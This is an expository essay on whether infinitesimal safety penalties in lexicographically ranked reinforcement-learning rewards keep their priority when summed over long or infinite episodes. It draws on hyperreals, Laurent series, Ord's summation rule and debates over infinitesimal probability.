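# Do infinitesimal safety penalties stay small when they are added up over long episodes?

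## What is an infinitesimal safety penalty, and why does the length of the episode matter?

In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns numbers, called rewards, to the things a machine may bring about, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total. An infinitesimal safety penalty is a negative reward whose size is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Designers use infinitesimal quantities to rank two aims strictly, so that the second aim matters only when the first is tied. An infinitesimal safety penalty puts safety second. To put safety first, a designer can use an ordinary penalty for harm and an infinitesimal reward for the task. The ranking clearly holds for any single reward, but the algorithm compares totals, and an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) may contain a great many rewards.

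### Rewards, policies and totals

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the present state and the chosen action. For a warehouse robot, the states might be positions on the floor, the actions might be moves, and the rewards might be +1 for delivering a parcel and −5 for a collision. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

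A policy assigns an action to each state. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the total of that stream is the return. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, write it in the usual way as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. When the episode stops after a known number of steps, a designer can also set γ to 1 and take the plain sum. The value of a policy in a state is the return it earns on average from there, and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

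All of this requires adding rewards and comparing totals, so any number system that replaces the real numbers must support both operations.

### Why a large penalty is not a priority

In some applications, designers want one aim that no amount of success on the others can outweigh. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which must first avoid collisions, then obey traffic rules, and only then attend to fuel and comfort. The paper calls it unacceptable to put comfort above collision avoidance, and its method trains a controller first to reduce accumulated safety costs and then to increase reward. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents another algorithm for ranked objectives, also treats safety as the usual top priority.

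No real-valued penalty, however large, can outweigh every possible total of smaller rewards, because the real numbers have the Archimedean property. This means that for any positive real number r and any real number y, however large, some whole number n makes nr greater than y. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and each minute saved earns a reward of 1. Then 1,001 saved minutes outweigh a collision. If the designer raises the penalty to a million, 1,000,001 saved minutes outweigh it.

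Shakerinava and his co-authors illustrate this with an agent that must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. If the agent minimises path length plus a fixed multiple of the distance travelled inside the region, it cuts through a corner of the region, because the distance saved outweighs the penalty. If it minimises the unsafe distance first and the path length second, it goes around the region.

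Medical applications show how such trade-offs arise. *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) trains a policy for drug treatment in simulated sepsis, with a reward of −250 for death, +250 for recovery, and a deduction of 1 for each unit of drug. If we ignore a further term that tracks the patient's condition, the deduction for 500 units of drug equals the entire difference in reward between recovery and death. Presumably nobody intended that trade-off, but it follows from the reward values. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) gives mortality ten times the weight of pain. Both terms run from 0 to 1, so although a full unit of mortality outweighs any possible pain relief, a full unit of pain relief outweighs any rise in the mortality term of less than 0.1.

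Real numbers can sometimes express a priority. If the agent can earn at most M from the task over the whole episode, a guaranteed collision with a penalty greater than M is never worth it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) applies the same idea to each decision, using a function that compresses the agent's own valuation of each action so that every forbidden action scores below the best permitted one. Shakerinava and his co-authors acknowledge that a simpler single-number reward may be enough where the environment is known and fixed.

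To choose a large enough penalty, the designer has to know how long the episode will be. With up to 1 unit of reward per step, M can be as large as the number of steps, so a penalty that suffices for an episode of a hundred steps can be too small for one of a thousand. The designer also has to know how small the risks can be. A collision with probability p reduces the expected return by only p times the penalty, so for any fixed penalty, some risks are small enough for extra reward to outweigh them. No real-number penalty preserves the ranking for every episode length and every difference in risk.

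### Alexander's case for other numbers

Practitioners knew about this difficulty before anyone proposed changing the number system. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists it among four main obstacles to writing good reward functions. Its example is cancer treatment, in which "the death of a patient should be avoided at any cost". An infinitely negative reward would express this, but it breaks the standard algorithms, so designers use arbitrary finite values instead. Adding a finite number to −∞ or multiplying it by a positive number still gives −∞, so a treatment with a 1 per cent risk of death and one with a 50 per cent risk both have the value −∞, and the algorithm cannot tell them apart.

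Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, generalises this example. A robotic surgeon has an endless list of bad procedures open to it, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. "Significantly" means by at least some fixed positive amount r. If the rewards are real numbers, the first k steps down the list lower the reward by at least kr. By the Archimedean property, this drop eventually exceeds the distance to the reward for killing the patient, so some procedure on the list receives a lower reward than killing the patient does. No real-valued rewards can therefore preserve the ranking while keeping every gap at least r. Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, since a generally intelligent agent should at least be able to attempt tasks with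 this structure.

The theorem is sound, but it needs both the endless list and the fixed gap. Without the fixed gap, real numbers can rank everything correctly if the procedures are assigned −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, and death is assigned −1. Alexander discusses this option and notes its drawback, which is that the later differences become so small that any measurement error is larger than they are. A hospital also has no endless list of procedures. Alexander responds with an example from mathematics, where theories of increasing strength indisputably form such a list, and argues that a contrived task is still a task. That may be so, but an agent trained on real-valued rewards can still attempt a task whose grades real numbers cannot represent, so the theorem alone seems to give only weak support to the conclusion about general intelligence.

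He also considers the objection that a million is as good as infinity, and replies with an environment in which the waits between large rewards grow until a reward of a million is too small to justify them. For safety, this reply matters more than the surgeon's list. If ordinary rewards keep accumulating and nobody knows where they stop, a designer has reason to worry about a penalty of fixed size, even without believing that there are infinitely many grades of harm.

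### Three ways to write two levels

A reward with two levels has a main part and a second part that matters only when the main parts are tied. The three common ways to write such a reward all put single rewards in the same order.

**Hyperreal numbers.** Keisler (2007), in *Foundations of Infinitesimal Calculus*, calls a number infinitesimal if its absolute value is smaller than every positive real, finite if its absolute value is smaller than some real, and infinite if it is larger than all of them. The hyperreal numbers extend the reals by infinitesimal and infinite numbers. One way to build them starts from endless sequences of real numbers, which one adds and multiplies entry by entry. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes the sequence 5, 5, 5, …

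Comparing two sequences that cross back and forth requires a rule for which positions matter. A free ultrafilter provides one by classifying every set of positions as either large or negligible. Exactly one of a set and its complement is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, any set containing a large set is large, and every finite set is negligible. One sequence is smaller than another if its entries are smaller on a large set of positions, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set.

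The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … represents an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real. It is greater than zero because every entry is positive. For any positive real r, the entry 1/k is smaller than r whenever k exceeds 1/r. This leaves only finitely many exceptions, and a finite set is negligible, so the number is smaller than r. By the same reasoning, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … represents a number larger than every real, and because all its entries are whole numbers, it is an infinite whole number.

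The main advantage of the hyperreals is the transfer principle, by which every first-order statement true of the reals (roughly, one about all numbers or some number, but not about all sets of numbers) is also true of the hyperreals. Division, square roots and the rules for inequalities all carry over. The drawback is that nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter, only prove that one exists. Alexander thinks this severely limits the practical use of hyperreal rewards and reserves them for abstract proofs. Keisler reports that Kanovei and Shelah later defined a hyperreal system explicitly within set theory, which somewhat weakens the objection that the system rests on an arbitrary choice. But their definition still doesn't give a computer a way to determine which sets of positions are large.

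A **formal Laurent series** is an expression such as 5ε⁻¹ − 2 + 3ε + 4ε², with real coefficients and whole-number powers of the symbol ε. It can have infinitely many positive powers but only finitely many negative ones. The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power where they differ. For example, 999,999ε⁵ is smaller than 0.00001ε⁴ because its coefficient at ε⁴ is 0. The coefficient of ε⁰ is the ordinary part, positive powers of ε are infinitesimal, and ε⁻¹ is infinite.

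Alexander considers this system fairly practical for simple tasks, and a program can store a short list of coefficients. But the system has fewer numbers than the hyperreals. It has no square root of ε, for example, so it doesn't obey every law of the reals. Alexander also proves that an endless climb through its ranks eventually passes any given series, so there can't be infinitely many ranks with another above them all. That limit hardly matters for two levels. The lack of a transfer principle will matter, because it leaves the series with no ready-made way to add up a reward over infinitely many steps.

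With **lexicographically ordered vectors**, the designer writes each reward as a pair (a, b) instead of a single number. As in a dictionary, the first entries decide the order unless they are equal, in which case the second entries do, so (1, −1,000,000) beats (0, 0). Rewards add entry by entry, every entry is an ordinary real number, and existing software can handle them. However, the vectors have no multiplication that combines the levels of priority, and a fixed number of entries means a fixed number of levels. Shakerinava and his co-authors derive such vectors from axioms about preference, but regard them as appropriate only where the aims really admit no trade-off, which may be uncommon.

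No function can turn these pairs into single real numbers while keeping their order. Suppose some function f did. For each real number a, the scores f(a, 0) and f(a, 1) would be the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different values of a would not overlap. Each interval would contain a rational number, so every real number a would have its own rational number. That is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational numbers.

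Ranking pairs (a, b) by a, with b breaking ties, gives the same order as ranking the numbers a + bε. If two of these numbers differ in a, their difference is a nonzero real number plus a finite multiple of ε. Keisler proves that a finite multiple of an infinitesimal is itself infinitesimal, so the ε term cannot reverse the order set by a. If the numbers have the same a, b determines their order.

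### Two designs and a one-off choice

Let r be the task reward for a step and c the safety cost, both ordinary real numbers. A designer can combine them in two ways:

$$\text{tie-breaking: } r - c\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{safety-first: } -c + r\,\varepsilon$$

In the tie-breaking design the safety penalty is infinitesimal, so the agent does the task as well as it can and considers safety only when choosing between equally good outcomes. This suits minor harms, such as scuffs on the warehouse shelving. The safety-first design makes the task reward infinitesimal instead, so the agent considers the task only when outcomes are equally safe. Shakerinava and his co-authors give a small example of the safety-first design, a grid where some moves carry a one-in-ten chance of disaster. From one square the agent gives up a large reward because the other direction is safer. From another, where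 both directions are equally safe, it goes for the reward.

The two formulas have the same form, a + bε, with task and safety exchanged. Because ε is positive, dividing every reward by it leaves their ranking unchanged, just as converting pounds to pence would. The safety-first reward becomes r − c/ε, an ordinary task reward with an infinite penalty. This is the kind of penalty needed in the cancer example, except that 1/ε, unlike −∞, still distinguishes a 1 per cent risk from a 50 per cent one. The tie-breaking reward becomes r/ε − c, in which the penalty is an ordinary number but safety still comes second. Priority depends on the ratio between the two levels, not on whether the penalty is infinitesimal or infinite, so the same sums work for both kinds of penalty.

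A single choice by the agent between option A and option B is enough to test both designs. Option B brings no reward and no penalty. There is no discounting, so every step counts in full.

In the tie-breaking design, A receives a reward of 1 once and then a penalty of ε at each of n steps, so its return is 1 − nε. A is meant to rank above B because it does better at the task. The safety-first design reverses the signs: A receives a penalty of 1 once for doing harm and then a reward of ε at each of n steps. Its return is −1 + nε, and B is meant to rank above A.

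Both rankings hold for every standard n, that is, for every ordinary whole number. For such an n, 1/n is a positive real number, and ε is smaller than every positive real number, so ε < 1/n and therefore nε < 1. Hence 1 − nε is positive and −1 + nε is negative. Since nε is still infinitesimal, A's return stays infinitely close to 1 in the first design and to −1 in the second. By contrast, a real penalty of 0.001 a step would cancel the gain of 1 at the thousandth step.

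The proof relies on 1/n being a real number, which it is not when n is infinite. An episode can be infinitely long in two ways. It may never end, in which case n runs through all the ordinary whole numbers without a last one, and it is unclear whether the penalties have a sum. Or the number of steps may be an infinite whole number, such as the one that the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents. Then 1/n is also infinitesimal, and it can be larger or smaller than ε. Keisler warns that the product of an infinitesimal and an infinite number follows no general rule: ε² times 1/ε is infinitesimal, ε times 1/ε is exactly 1, and ε times 1/ε² is infinite. Whether A still beats B after infinitely many steps depends on which of these cases nε falls into.

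## Do infinitely many infinitesimal penalties have a sum?

In an episode that never ends, the running totals of the penalties are ε, 2ε, 3ε, and so on. A sum for the whole episode would have to be a single number that these totals approach. When the totals are real numbers that rise but stay below some fixed bound, they always approach their least upper bound, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. For example, the least upper bound of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … is 1. The infinitesimal totals also stay below a fixed bound, since nε is less than 1 for every standard n, but they have no least upper bound.

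### The missing least upper bound

Suppose s is an upper bound on the totals nε for all standard n. If n is standard, so is n + 1, and therefore (n + 1)ε ≤ s. Subtracting ε from both sides gives nε ≤ s − ε. This holds for every standard n, so s − ε is a smaller upper bound, which means the totals have no least upper bound.

The upper bounds include every positive real number and √ε, which is itself infinitesimal, but there is no smallest upper bound.

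The proof uses only subtraction and order, so changing the notation does not avoid it. It applies unchanged to Laurent series. For lexicographic pairs, the totals (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), … are all less than (1, 0), but they have no least upper bound, because if s is an upper bound, so is the smaller pair s − (0, 1).

Probability theory has the same difficulty. In Kolmogorov's standard axioms, the probability of the union of a growing sequence of events is the least upper bound of their probabilities. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, build a theory with infinitesimal probabilities and must give up this axiom, because a bounded set may have no least upper bound once there are infinitesimals. Their example is the set of all infinitesimals.

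### Why transfer does not help

The transfer principle carries the laws of real arithmetic over to the hyperreals. It also carries over the least upper bound property, but only for internal sets.

Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite Lotteries, Spinners, and the Applicability of Hyperreals*, describe internal sets using sequences. A sequence of sets of real numbers A₁, A₂, A₃, … represents an internal set. A hyperreal with entries x₁, x₂, x₃, … belongs to it if xₖ lies in Aₖ for a large set of positions k. All other sets of hyperreals are external. For example, if Aₖ is {1, 2, …, k}, the internal set contains every standard positive whole number, such as 5, which lies in every Aₖ from the fifth onwards. It also contains the infinite number N represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, along with N − 1, N − 2 and many other infinite numbers.

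By transfer, every non-empty internal set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The set of totals ε, 2ε, 3ε, … over the standard whole numbers has upper bounds but no least one, so it is external. The sequence of running totals, restricted to the standard whole numbers, is also external, so we cannot use transfer to give it a sum.

If n runs through all the whole numbers of the hyperreal system, including infinite ones, the totals nε form an internal sequence and transfer applies, but the totals then have no upper bound. This follows from the transferred form of the Archimedean property, which Bottazzi and Katz write out. It says that any positive hyperreal, multiplied by a suitable whole number, possibly an infinite one, exceeds any other given hyperreal. The series therefore diverges, just as 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + … does in the reals. If n runs through only the standard whole numbers,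 the totals are bounded but have no least upper bound.

### Discounting does not make the series converge

Shrinking the later penalties is the usual way to make an infinite sum behave. Let the penalty at step t be εγᵗ, where γ is a standard discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the first n penalties add up to

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1-0.9^{n}}{1-0.9} = 10\varepsilon - 10\varepsilon\cdot 0.9^{n} ,$$

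and the obvious candidate for the sum is 10ε.

A sequence of totals converges to S in the order topology if, for every positive number d in the system, the totals eventually come within d of S and stay there. In the hyperreals d can be an infinitesimal, such as ε², which makes this condition much stricter. The remainder after n penalties is 10ε · 0.9ⁿ, which is smaller than ε² only if 10 · 0.9ⁿ is smaller than ε. But 10 · 0.9ⁿ is a positive real number for every standard n, and ε is smaller than every positive real number. The remainder therefore exceeds ε² after any standard number of penalties, so the totals do not converge to 10ε.

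The totals do not converge to any other number either. If they came within ε²/2 of some number and stayed there, consecutive totals would differ by less than ε², but they differ by ε · 0.9ⁿ, which is larger. The same argument works for every standard γ between 0 and 1.

Ordinary rewards have the same problem. The totals 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … do not converge to 1 in the hyperreals, because the gap of 1/2ⁿ never falls below ε. In the hyperreals built from sequences, totals that keep changing never converge. Suppose they converged to S, and list their non-zero distances from S as d₁, d₂, d₃, … Each distance is a positive hyperreal, so a sequence of positive reals represents it. Form a new sequence whose k-th entry is half the smallest of the k-th entries of d₁ to dₖ. This sequence represents a positive hyperreal smaller than every distance on the list, because its entries are smaller than those of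 any given distance at all but finitely many positions. The totals keep changing, so they differ from S infinitely often, each time by more than this hyperreal, and therefore do not converge to S. A limit taken over the standard steps is thus of no use for summing hyperreal rewards, discounted or not.

### Laurent series and the Levi-Civita field

Limits work better in the smaller number systems. A sequence of Laurent series converges if, for every power of ε, the coefficients up to that power eventually stop changing. This is convergence in the valuation topology, which measures the size of a series by its lowest power. A sum of infinitely many terms can converge only if the terms tend to zero in this topology, meaning that their lowest powers increase without bound. The sum ε + ε² + ε³ + … meets this condition and converges to the series in which every positive power has the coefficient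 1.

A constant penalty doesn't meet this condition, because the coefficient of ε in the running total goes 1, 2, 3, … and never stops changing. Discounting doesn't help, since with γ = 0.9 the coefficient goes 1, 1.9, 2.71, … and also changes at every step.

The Levi-Civita field adds fractional powers to this system, so that ε has a square root. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, Transfer, and Infinitesimal Modeling of Infinite Processes*, point out that the totals nε do not converge in this field, even though it is complete in the order topology. Completeness guarantees a limit only for totals that get arbitrarily close to one another, and successive totals here always differ by ε. They add that the field has no counterpart to the hyperreals' internal sums of infinite length. This matters in practice because Laurent series are the numbers that a program can store, and the repairs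 below all rely on tools that Laurent series lack.

A designer could still sum the coefficients of each power of ε separately, as ordinary real series. The discounted penalties would then total 10ε, and the constant penalty would have an infinite coefficient. But this method keeps a separate total for each level of priority instead of adding the rewards as single numbers.

### Stopping at an infinite step

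The most direct fix is to give the episode a last step, numbered by an infinite whole number N. Let the sequence N₁, N₂, N₃, … represent N, and let ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, … represent the penalty ε. For each k, adding Nₖ copies of the real number εₖ gives the ordinary finite sum Nₖεₖ. The sequence N₁ε₁, N₂ε₂, N₃ε₃, … represents the hyperreal Nε, which is the total of a constant penalty ε over the horizon N. Because the sum for each k is finite, transfer applies, so such hyperfinite sums obey the same first-order laws as finite ones.

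Once N and ε are given, the total is exactly Nε, with no further dependence on the ultrafilter. For a fixed ε, the total depends entirely on N, so one more step adds ε and twice as many steps double it. There is no natural place to stop, since N − 1 is infinite whenever N is, and so there is no first infinite number. Whether Nε is still infinitesimal depends on how N compares with 1/ε, which can't be determined if the episode is described only as never-ending.

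A hyperfinite horizon may also not represent a never-ending episode. Bottazzi and Katz report an objection by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, who considers a benefit enjoyed every day for eternity. There are countably many future days, so they can be listed as first, second, third and so on. But there are uncountably many whole numbers between 1 and an infinite hyperreal number M, so M is not the number of days.

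Bottazzi and Katz reply that in the 1930s the logician Skolem built a countable number system that contains infinite whole numbers, in which the numbers from 1 to M are also countable. They also deny that "for the rest of time" has to mean the standard whole numbers. Physics may well predict a last moment, in which case a model with a last step is more accurate.

The first reply answers the objection about cardinality, but Skolem's numbers are still ordered differently from the days. Infinite numbers such as M − 1 and M − 2 come between the standard numbers and M, and they correspond to no day in an endless sequence. The second reply seems better. A hyperfinite horizon makes sense as an idealisation of a very long episode that ends, but using it to model an endless episode adds steps that the agent never reaches.

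### Ord's rule

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, proposes a fixed stopping point. He writes ω for the infinite number that the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents, and defines every infinite sum as the sum up to ω. In practice, one writes down the running totals of a stream and reads them as a hyperreal:

$$1+1+1+\cdots = [1, 2, 3, \ldots] = \omega , \qquad 2+2+2+\cdots = [2, 4, 6, \ldots] = 2\omega .$$

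Under this rule, the stream 0, 1, 1, 1, … sums to ω − 1, so changing a single step still changes the total, which would not happen if the total were +∞. When an ordinary series converges, Ord's sum differs from the usual one by at most an infinitesimal. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … sums to 1 − 1/2^ω.

Ord intended the rule for streams of real numbers. He lists a lack of closure among its limitations, because the sums may be infinite or infinitesimal but the method does not directly allow adding terms that are not real numbers themselves. Penalties of size ε are not real numbers, so strictly speaking the rule gives no value to a stream of them.

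We can easily extend Ord's rule to the tie-breaking design by applying it separately to the task rewards and the safety costs, then multiplying the safety total by ε. A constant penalty of ε per step then adds up to ωε, whose size depends on which infinitesimal the designer chose. The total is 1 if ε is 1/ω, but only 1/ω, an infinitesimal, if ε is 1/ω².

The extension has a serious defect, and Ord describes it in terms of infinite values. If a world contains ω units of value at every time, multiplying by the number of times gives ω². But the rule already assigns ω² to the stream 1, 3, 5, …, which is worse at every single time. Dividing everything by ω² turns this into a problem about safety penalties. Let ε be 1/ω, and compare two policies:

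- The first incurs a penalty of ε at every step. Its total penalty is ωε, which is 1.
- The second incurs penalties of ε², 3ε², 5ε², … Its total penalty is ω²ε², which is also 1.

The second policy's penalty is infinitely smaller than the first's at every standard step, yet the totals are equal. If we double the second policy's penalties, its total becomes worse than the first's, although its penalty is still infinitely smaller at every standard step. This happens because the sum runs to step ω. The second stream's penalties overtake the first's somewhat past step ω/2, but those steps have infinite numbers and do not occur in an episode made up of standard steps. Ord mentions a related worry called spillover. A sum up to ω/2 would also cover every standard step, so the contributions between ω/2 and ω seem out of place.

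He suggests resolving the clash by letting all dimensions grow together from a finite start. If ω units at each time means one unit at each of infinitely many places, a growing square of times and places yields ω². On this reading, it is natural for the two worlds to have the same value, even though one is better at every time. That may be acceptable for value spread over space, but a safety penalty is not spread over anything, so it is hard to see what a designer would gain from the suggestion.

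### A comparison without a sum

Economists can compare endless streams without adding them up by using the overtaking criterion. It ranks one stream above another if its running total is higher from some step onwards. Ord observes that, for streams of real numbers, this criterion gives the same ranking as his rule does when one accepts only verdicts that hold for every ultrafilter.

With infinitesimal penalties, the overtaking criterion and the extended version of Ord's rule can disagree. In the one-off choice under the tie-breaking design, option A's total after n penalties is 1 − nε, and option B's is 0. A is ahead for every standard n, as the designer intended, so it wins under the overtaking criterion. The extended version of Ord's rule gives A a total of 1 − ωε. If ε is 1/ω, that total is 0 and the options tie. If ε is 2/ω, it is −1 and B wins. The same disagreement can arise in the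 safety-first design with the signs reversed, because −1 + nε is negative for every standard n but −1 + ωε can be positive.

Such a conflict cannot arise for real rewards. If one real stream is ahead at every standard step from some point on, transfer extends its lead to every infinite step. The lead of 1 − nε over 0 doesn't extend to every infinite step. It holds at the standard steps, which form an external set, and ends once n reaches 1/ε. So the intended ranking holds in an episode with only standard steps, and can fail only under a rule that also counts infinite steps.

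This favours the overtaking criterion, but that criterion leaves some pairs of streams unranked. It also gives only a ranking, and we need numbers to calculate the value of a policy, which is an average over chance outcomes. Ord makes the same point when he recommends his rule to people who need to compare uncertain prospects.

He also admits that there is no principled reason to prefer ω to other infinite numbers, and suggests that one might just pick a unit, as any platinum rod could have served as the metre. The choice does not matter when one real-valued stream overtakes another, because the ranking is the same at every infinite N. But it can decide the ranking when a reward of 1 is compared with a stream of penalties of size ε.

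### Limits over finite sets of steps

Benci and colleagues define infinite sums differently. They add up the terms over each finite set of steps, which gives a very large family of finite totals. A mathematical device that plays the same role as the ultrafilter then assigns the family a single number, called a Λ-limit. Λ is the collection of finite sets that the modeller chooses to use. Any two sets in Λ must be contained in a third set in Λ, and together the sets must cover all the steps. Unlike an ordinary limit, a Λ-limit always exists.

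Their main application is a fair lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. The number of tickets is α, the Λ-limit of the sizes of the finite sets, and each ticket has probability 1/α. The infinitesimal probabilities of all the tickets add up to exactly 1.

The definition, like Ord's, covers only real-valued terms. For the lottery, Benci and colleagues give every ticket a real weight, sum the weights, and multiply the sum by the infinitesimal factor. By the same method, a constant penalty of ε adds up to αε. However, the lottery's probabilities must add up to 1, which determines the size of the infinitesimal. The designer of a reward chooses the infinitesimal first, with no required total to determine it.

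If Λ contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, then α is [1, 2, 3, …] and the method coincides with Ord's rule. Even with this Λ, some totals depend on the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose the penalty falls only on even-numbered steps. The number of such steps is α/2 if α is even and (α − 1)/2 if α is odd, so the two possible totals differ by only ε/2. The ultrafilter determines whether α is even, but the modeller can make it even by keeping only the sets {1, …, 2m}. With the sets {1, …, m!}, the probability that the winning ticket is a multiple of k is exactly 1/k, for every standard k.

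Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, shows that some sets of tickets have far less determinate probabilities than the odd or the even numbers. This could affect penalties too. Suppose a robot is penalised at steps 1 to 9, not at steps 10 to 99, again at steps 100 to 999, and so on in blocks that grow tenfold. The share of penalised steps keeps swinging between about 10/11 and 1/11. Depending on the ultrafilter, the total can be close to 10αε/11 or to αε/11. If αε is 1, these are about 0.91 and 0.09, so an immediate reward of 0.5 outweighs the penalties on some ultrafilters and not on others.

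The choice of Λ can matter even more. Suppose each finite set consists of the numbers from 1 to n together with all the even numbers up to n². These sets meet the conditions on Λ, but odd-numbered steps now make up only an infinitesimal share of α. Benci and colleagues present the freedom to choose Λ as a way to build in properties that seem natural. For an episode, the natural sets are clearly the initial stretches of time, but choosing them is a judgement about the task that the mathematics doesn't require.

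### Pruss against Bottazzi and Katz

Each method so far leaves something to choose, and philosophers of probability have argued over whether such choices discredit infinitesimals. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, objects that even within a given hyperreal system, there is no rational ground for assigning one infinitesimal value rather than another. He rejects the common complaint that nobody can specify a particular hyperreal system.

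One of his examples involves two spinning pointers. The first stops at a random angle, and that angle is the result. The second also stops at a random angle, which is doubled to give the result. Both results are uniform over the circle. But with the second pointer, two stopping angles lead to each result, so its probability of giving any exact angle appears to be twice as large.

Pruss also proves two general theorems. In the first, he takes any assignment of probabilities and multiplies only the infinitesimal parts by a positive number, so that 1/2 + ε might become 1/2 + 2ε. This preserves all comparisons between events. In the second, he relabels the hyperreals while preserving addition and multiplication and leaving every real number in place. This also preserves all comparisons, and there are uncountably many such relabellings.

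Bottazzi and Katz accept both theorems but argue that the rival probabilities are external. To show this for the first theorem, they take a space of hyperfinitely many points, each with an infinitesimal probability. Doubling the infinitesimal parts doubles the probability of every point, so the points now add up to 2, but the probability of the whole space stays at 1 because it has no infinitesimal part. By transfer, an internal probability of the whole space must equal the sum over its points, so the doubled version is external. The relabellings are also external. The only relabelling of the real numbers that preserves their arithmetic leaves every number unchanged, and by transfer the same is true of internal relabellings of the hyperreals.

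They resolve the pointer example with a grid. If the results lie on a circle of 2n points, the second pointer must first stop on a finer circle of 4n points. Two of these points lead to each result, and each point has probability 1/(4n), so each result has probability 1/(2n), the same as for the first pointer. They conclude that, on a given hyperfinite space, exactly one internal probability treats all points alike.

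As a reply about probability, this is convincing to anyone who wants to use transfer, since there are no hyperfinite sums without internal objects. It is less clear how much of the reply carries over to rewards. Within the internal framework, an internal reward and a horizon N do still determine a single total, which is Nε for a constant penalty ε.

The argument against rescaling relies on probabilities having to add up to 1, so it does not carry over to rewards, which have no required total. If a designer replaces ε by 2ε, the new penalty is also internal and gives the same ranking over every standard number of steps. Over a hyperfinite horizon, however, the two penalties can give different rankings. Let Nε be 3/4. With a penalty of ε, option A in the one-off choice has a total of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 and beats B. With a penalty of 2ε, its total is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, and it loses. Pruss's complaint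 that nothing favours one infinitesimal over another is therefore stronger for rewards than for probabilities, because with rewards the arbitrary choice can change the decision.

Bottazzi and Katz foresee that a critic might next object to the choice of space, which for rewards corresponds to the choice of N. They answer that modellers who use only real numbers also have to choose a space, and that the different choices are compatible. The choices are compatible for the pointers, because a quarter of the circle has a probability infinitely close to 1/4 on every infinite grid. A finer grid therefore changes that probability by at most an infinitesimal.

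Horizons are not compatible in this sense. If Nε is 3/4, moving the last step from N to 2N changes A's total from 1/4 to −1/2 and reverses the ranking. Someone modelling pointers gets the same real-valued answers from any infinite grid, but a reward designer has to choose N and ε together, because the total depends on their product.

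## When do penalties over a hyperfinite horizon add up to a real loss?

A constant penalty ε over N steps adds up to Nε, so the size of the loss depends on how N compares with 1/ε. *Infinitesimal analysis*, a set of university course notes on the hyperreals, distinguishes three orders of magnitude: infinitesimal, appreciable (finite but not infinitesimal) and infinite. The total can have any of them. To keep the horizons below whole numbers, let H be an infinite whole number and let ε be 1/H². Then 1/√ε is H, 3/ε is 3H² and 1/ε² is H⁴, and the totals are

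$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\cdot\varepsilon=\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad \tfrac{3}{\varepsilon}\cdot\varepsilon=3,\qquad \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}}\cdot\varepsilon=\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

When each step has an infinitesimal penalty ε, the total loss depends on how long the infinite horizon is. It is infinitesimal over 1/√ε steps, exactly 3 over 3/ε steps, and infinite over 1/ε² steps.

### The one-off choice

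These totals settle the one-off choice between option A, whose return now depends on N, and option B, which always returns 0.

| Horizon N | Nε | Tie-breaking: A returns 1 − Nε | Safety-first: A returns −1 + Nε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√ε | √ε | 1 − √ε, A wins as intended | −1 + √ε, B wins as intended |
| 1/ε | 1 | 0, tie | 0, tie |
| 3/ε | 3 | −2, B wins | 2, A wins |
| 1/ε² | 1/ε | 1 − 1/ε, B wins | −1 + 1/ε, A wins |

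In both designs the intended ranking holds exactly when N is less than 1/ε. At this horizon, called the crossing, the lower-level total becomes as large as the difference at the higher level. If the designer raises the one-off amount from 1 to a million, the crossing moves to 1,000,000/ε. No real amount preserves the ranking at a horizon of 1/ε², because the lower-level total there is infinite.

Past the crossing, the safety-first robot's failure is worse than the tie-breaking robot's. The safety-first robot does real harm to collect task reward, which its design is meant to prevent. The tie-breaking robot gives up a delivery to avoid scuffing the shelves infinitely many times, which some designers might accept.

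### How far the ranking survives

In most tasks the penalty varies from step to step. *Theory HyperSum* (Fleuriot, 2026) defines the sum of a varying penalty entry by entry, in the same way as Nε, and proves the laws of these sums in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

For example, the totals over two consecutive stretches add up to the total over both. But the definition applies only to internal schedules. A schedule with a penalty of ε at every standard step and 0 at every later step is external, so it has no total under this definition, just as the series over the standard steps had none.

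An irregular schedule may have no simple formula for the crossing, but a theorem called overspill, or overflow, still guarantees that it comes only after an infinite number of steps. In the version in *Infinitesimal analysis*, if an internal set of whole numbers contains every standard whole number from some point on, it also contains every whole number from that point up to some infinite one.

The proof is immediate if the set contains every infinite whole number. Otherwise, the numbers beyond the starting point that the set leaves out form a non-empty internal set. Every such set of whole numbers has a least member, here called L. L cannot be standard, because the original set contains all the standard numbers from the starting point on. So L is infinite, and the original set contains everything from the starting point up to L − 1, which is also infinite.

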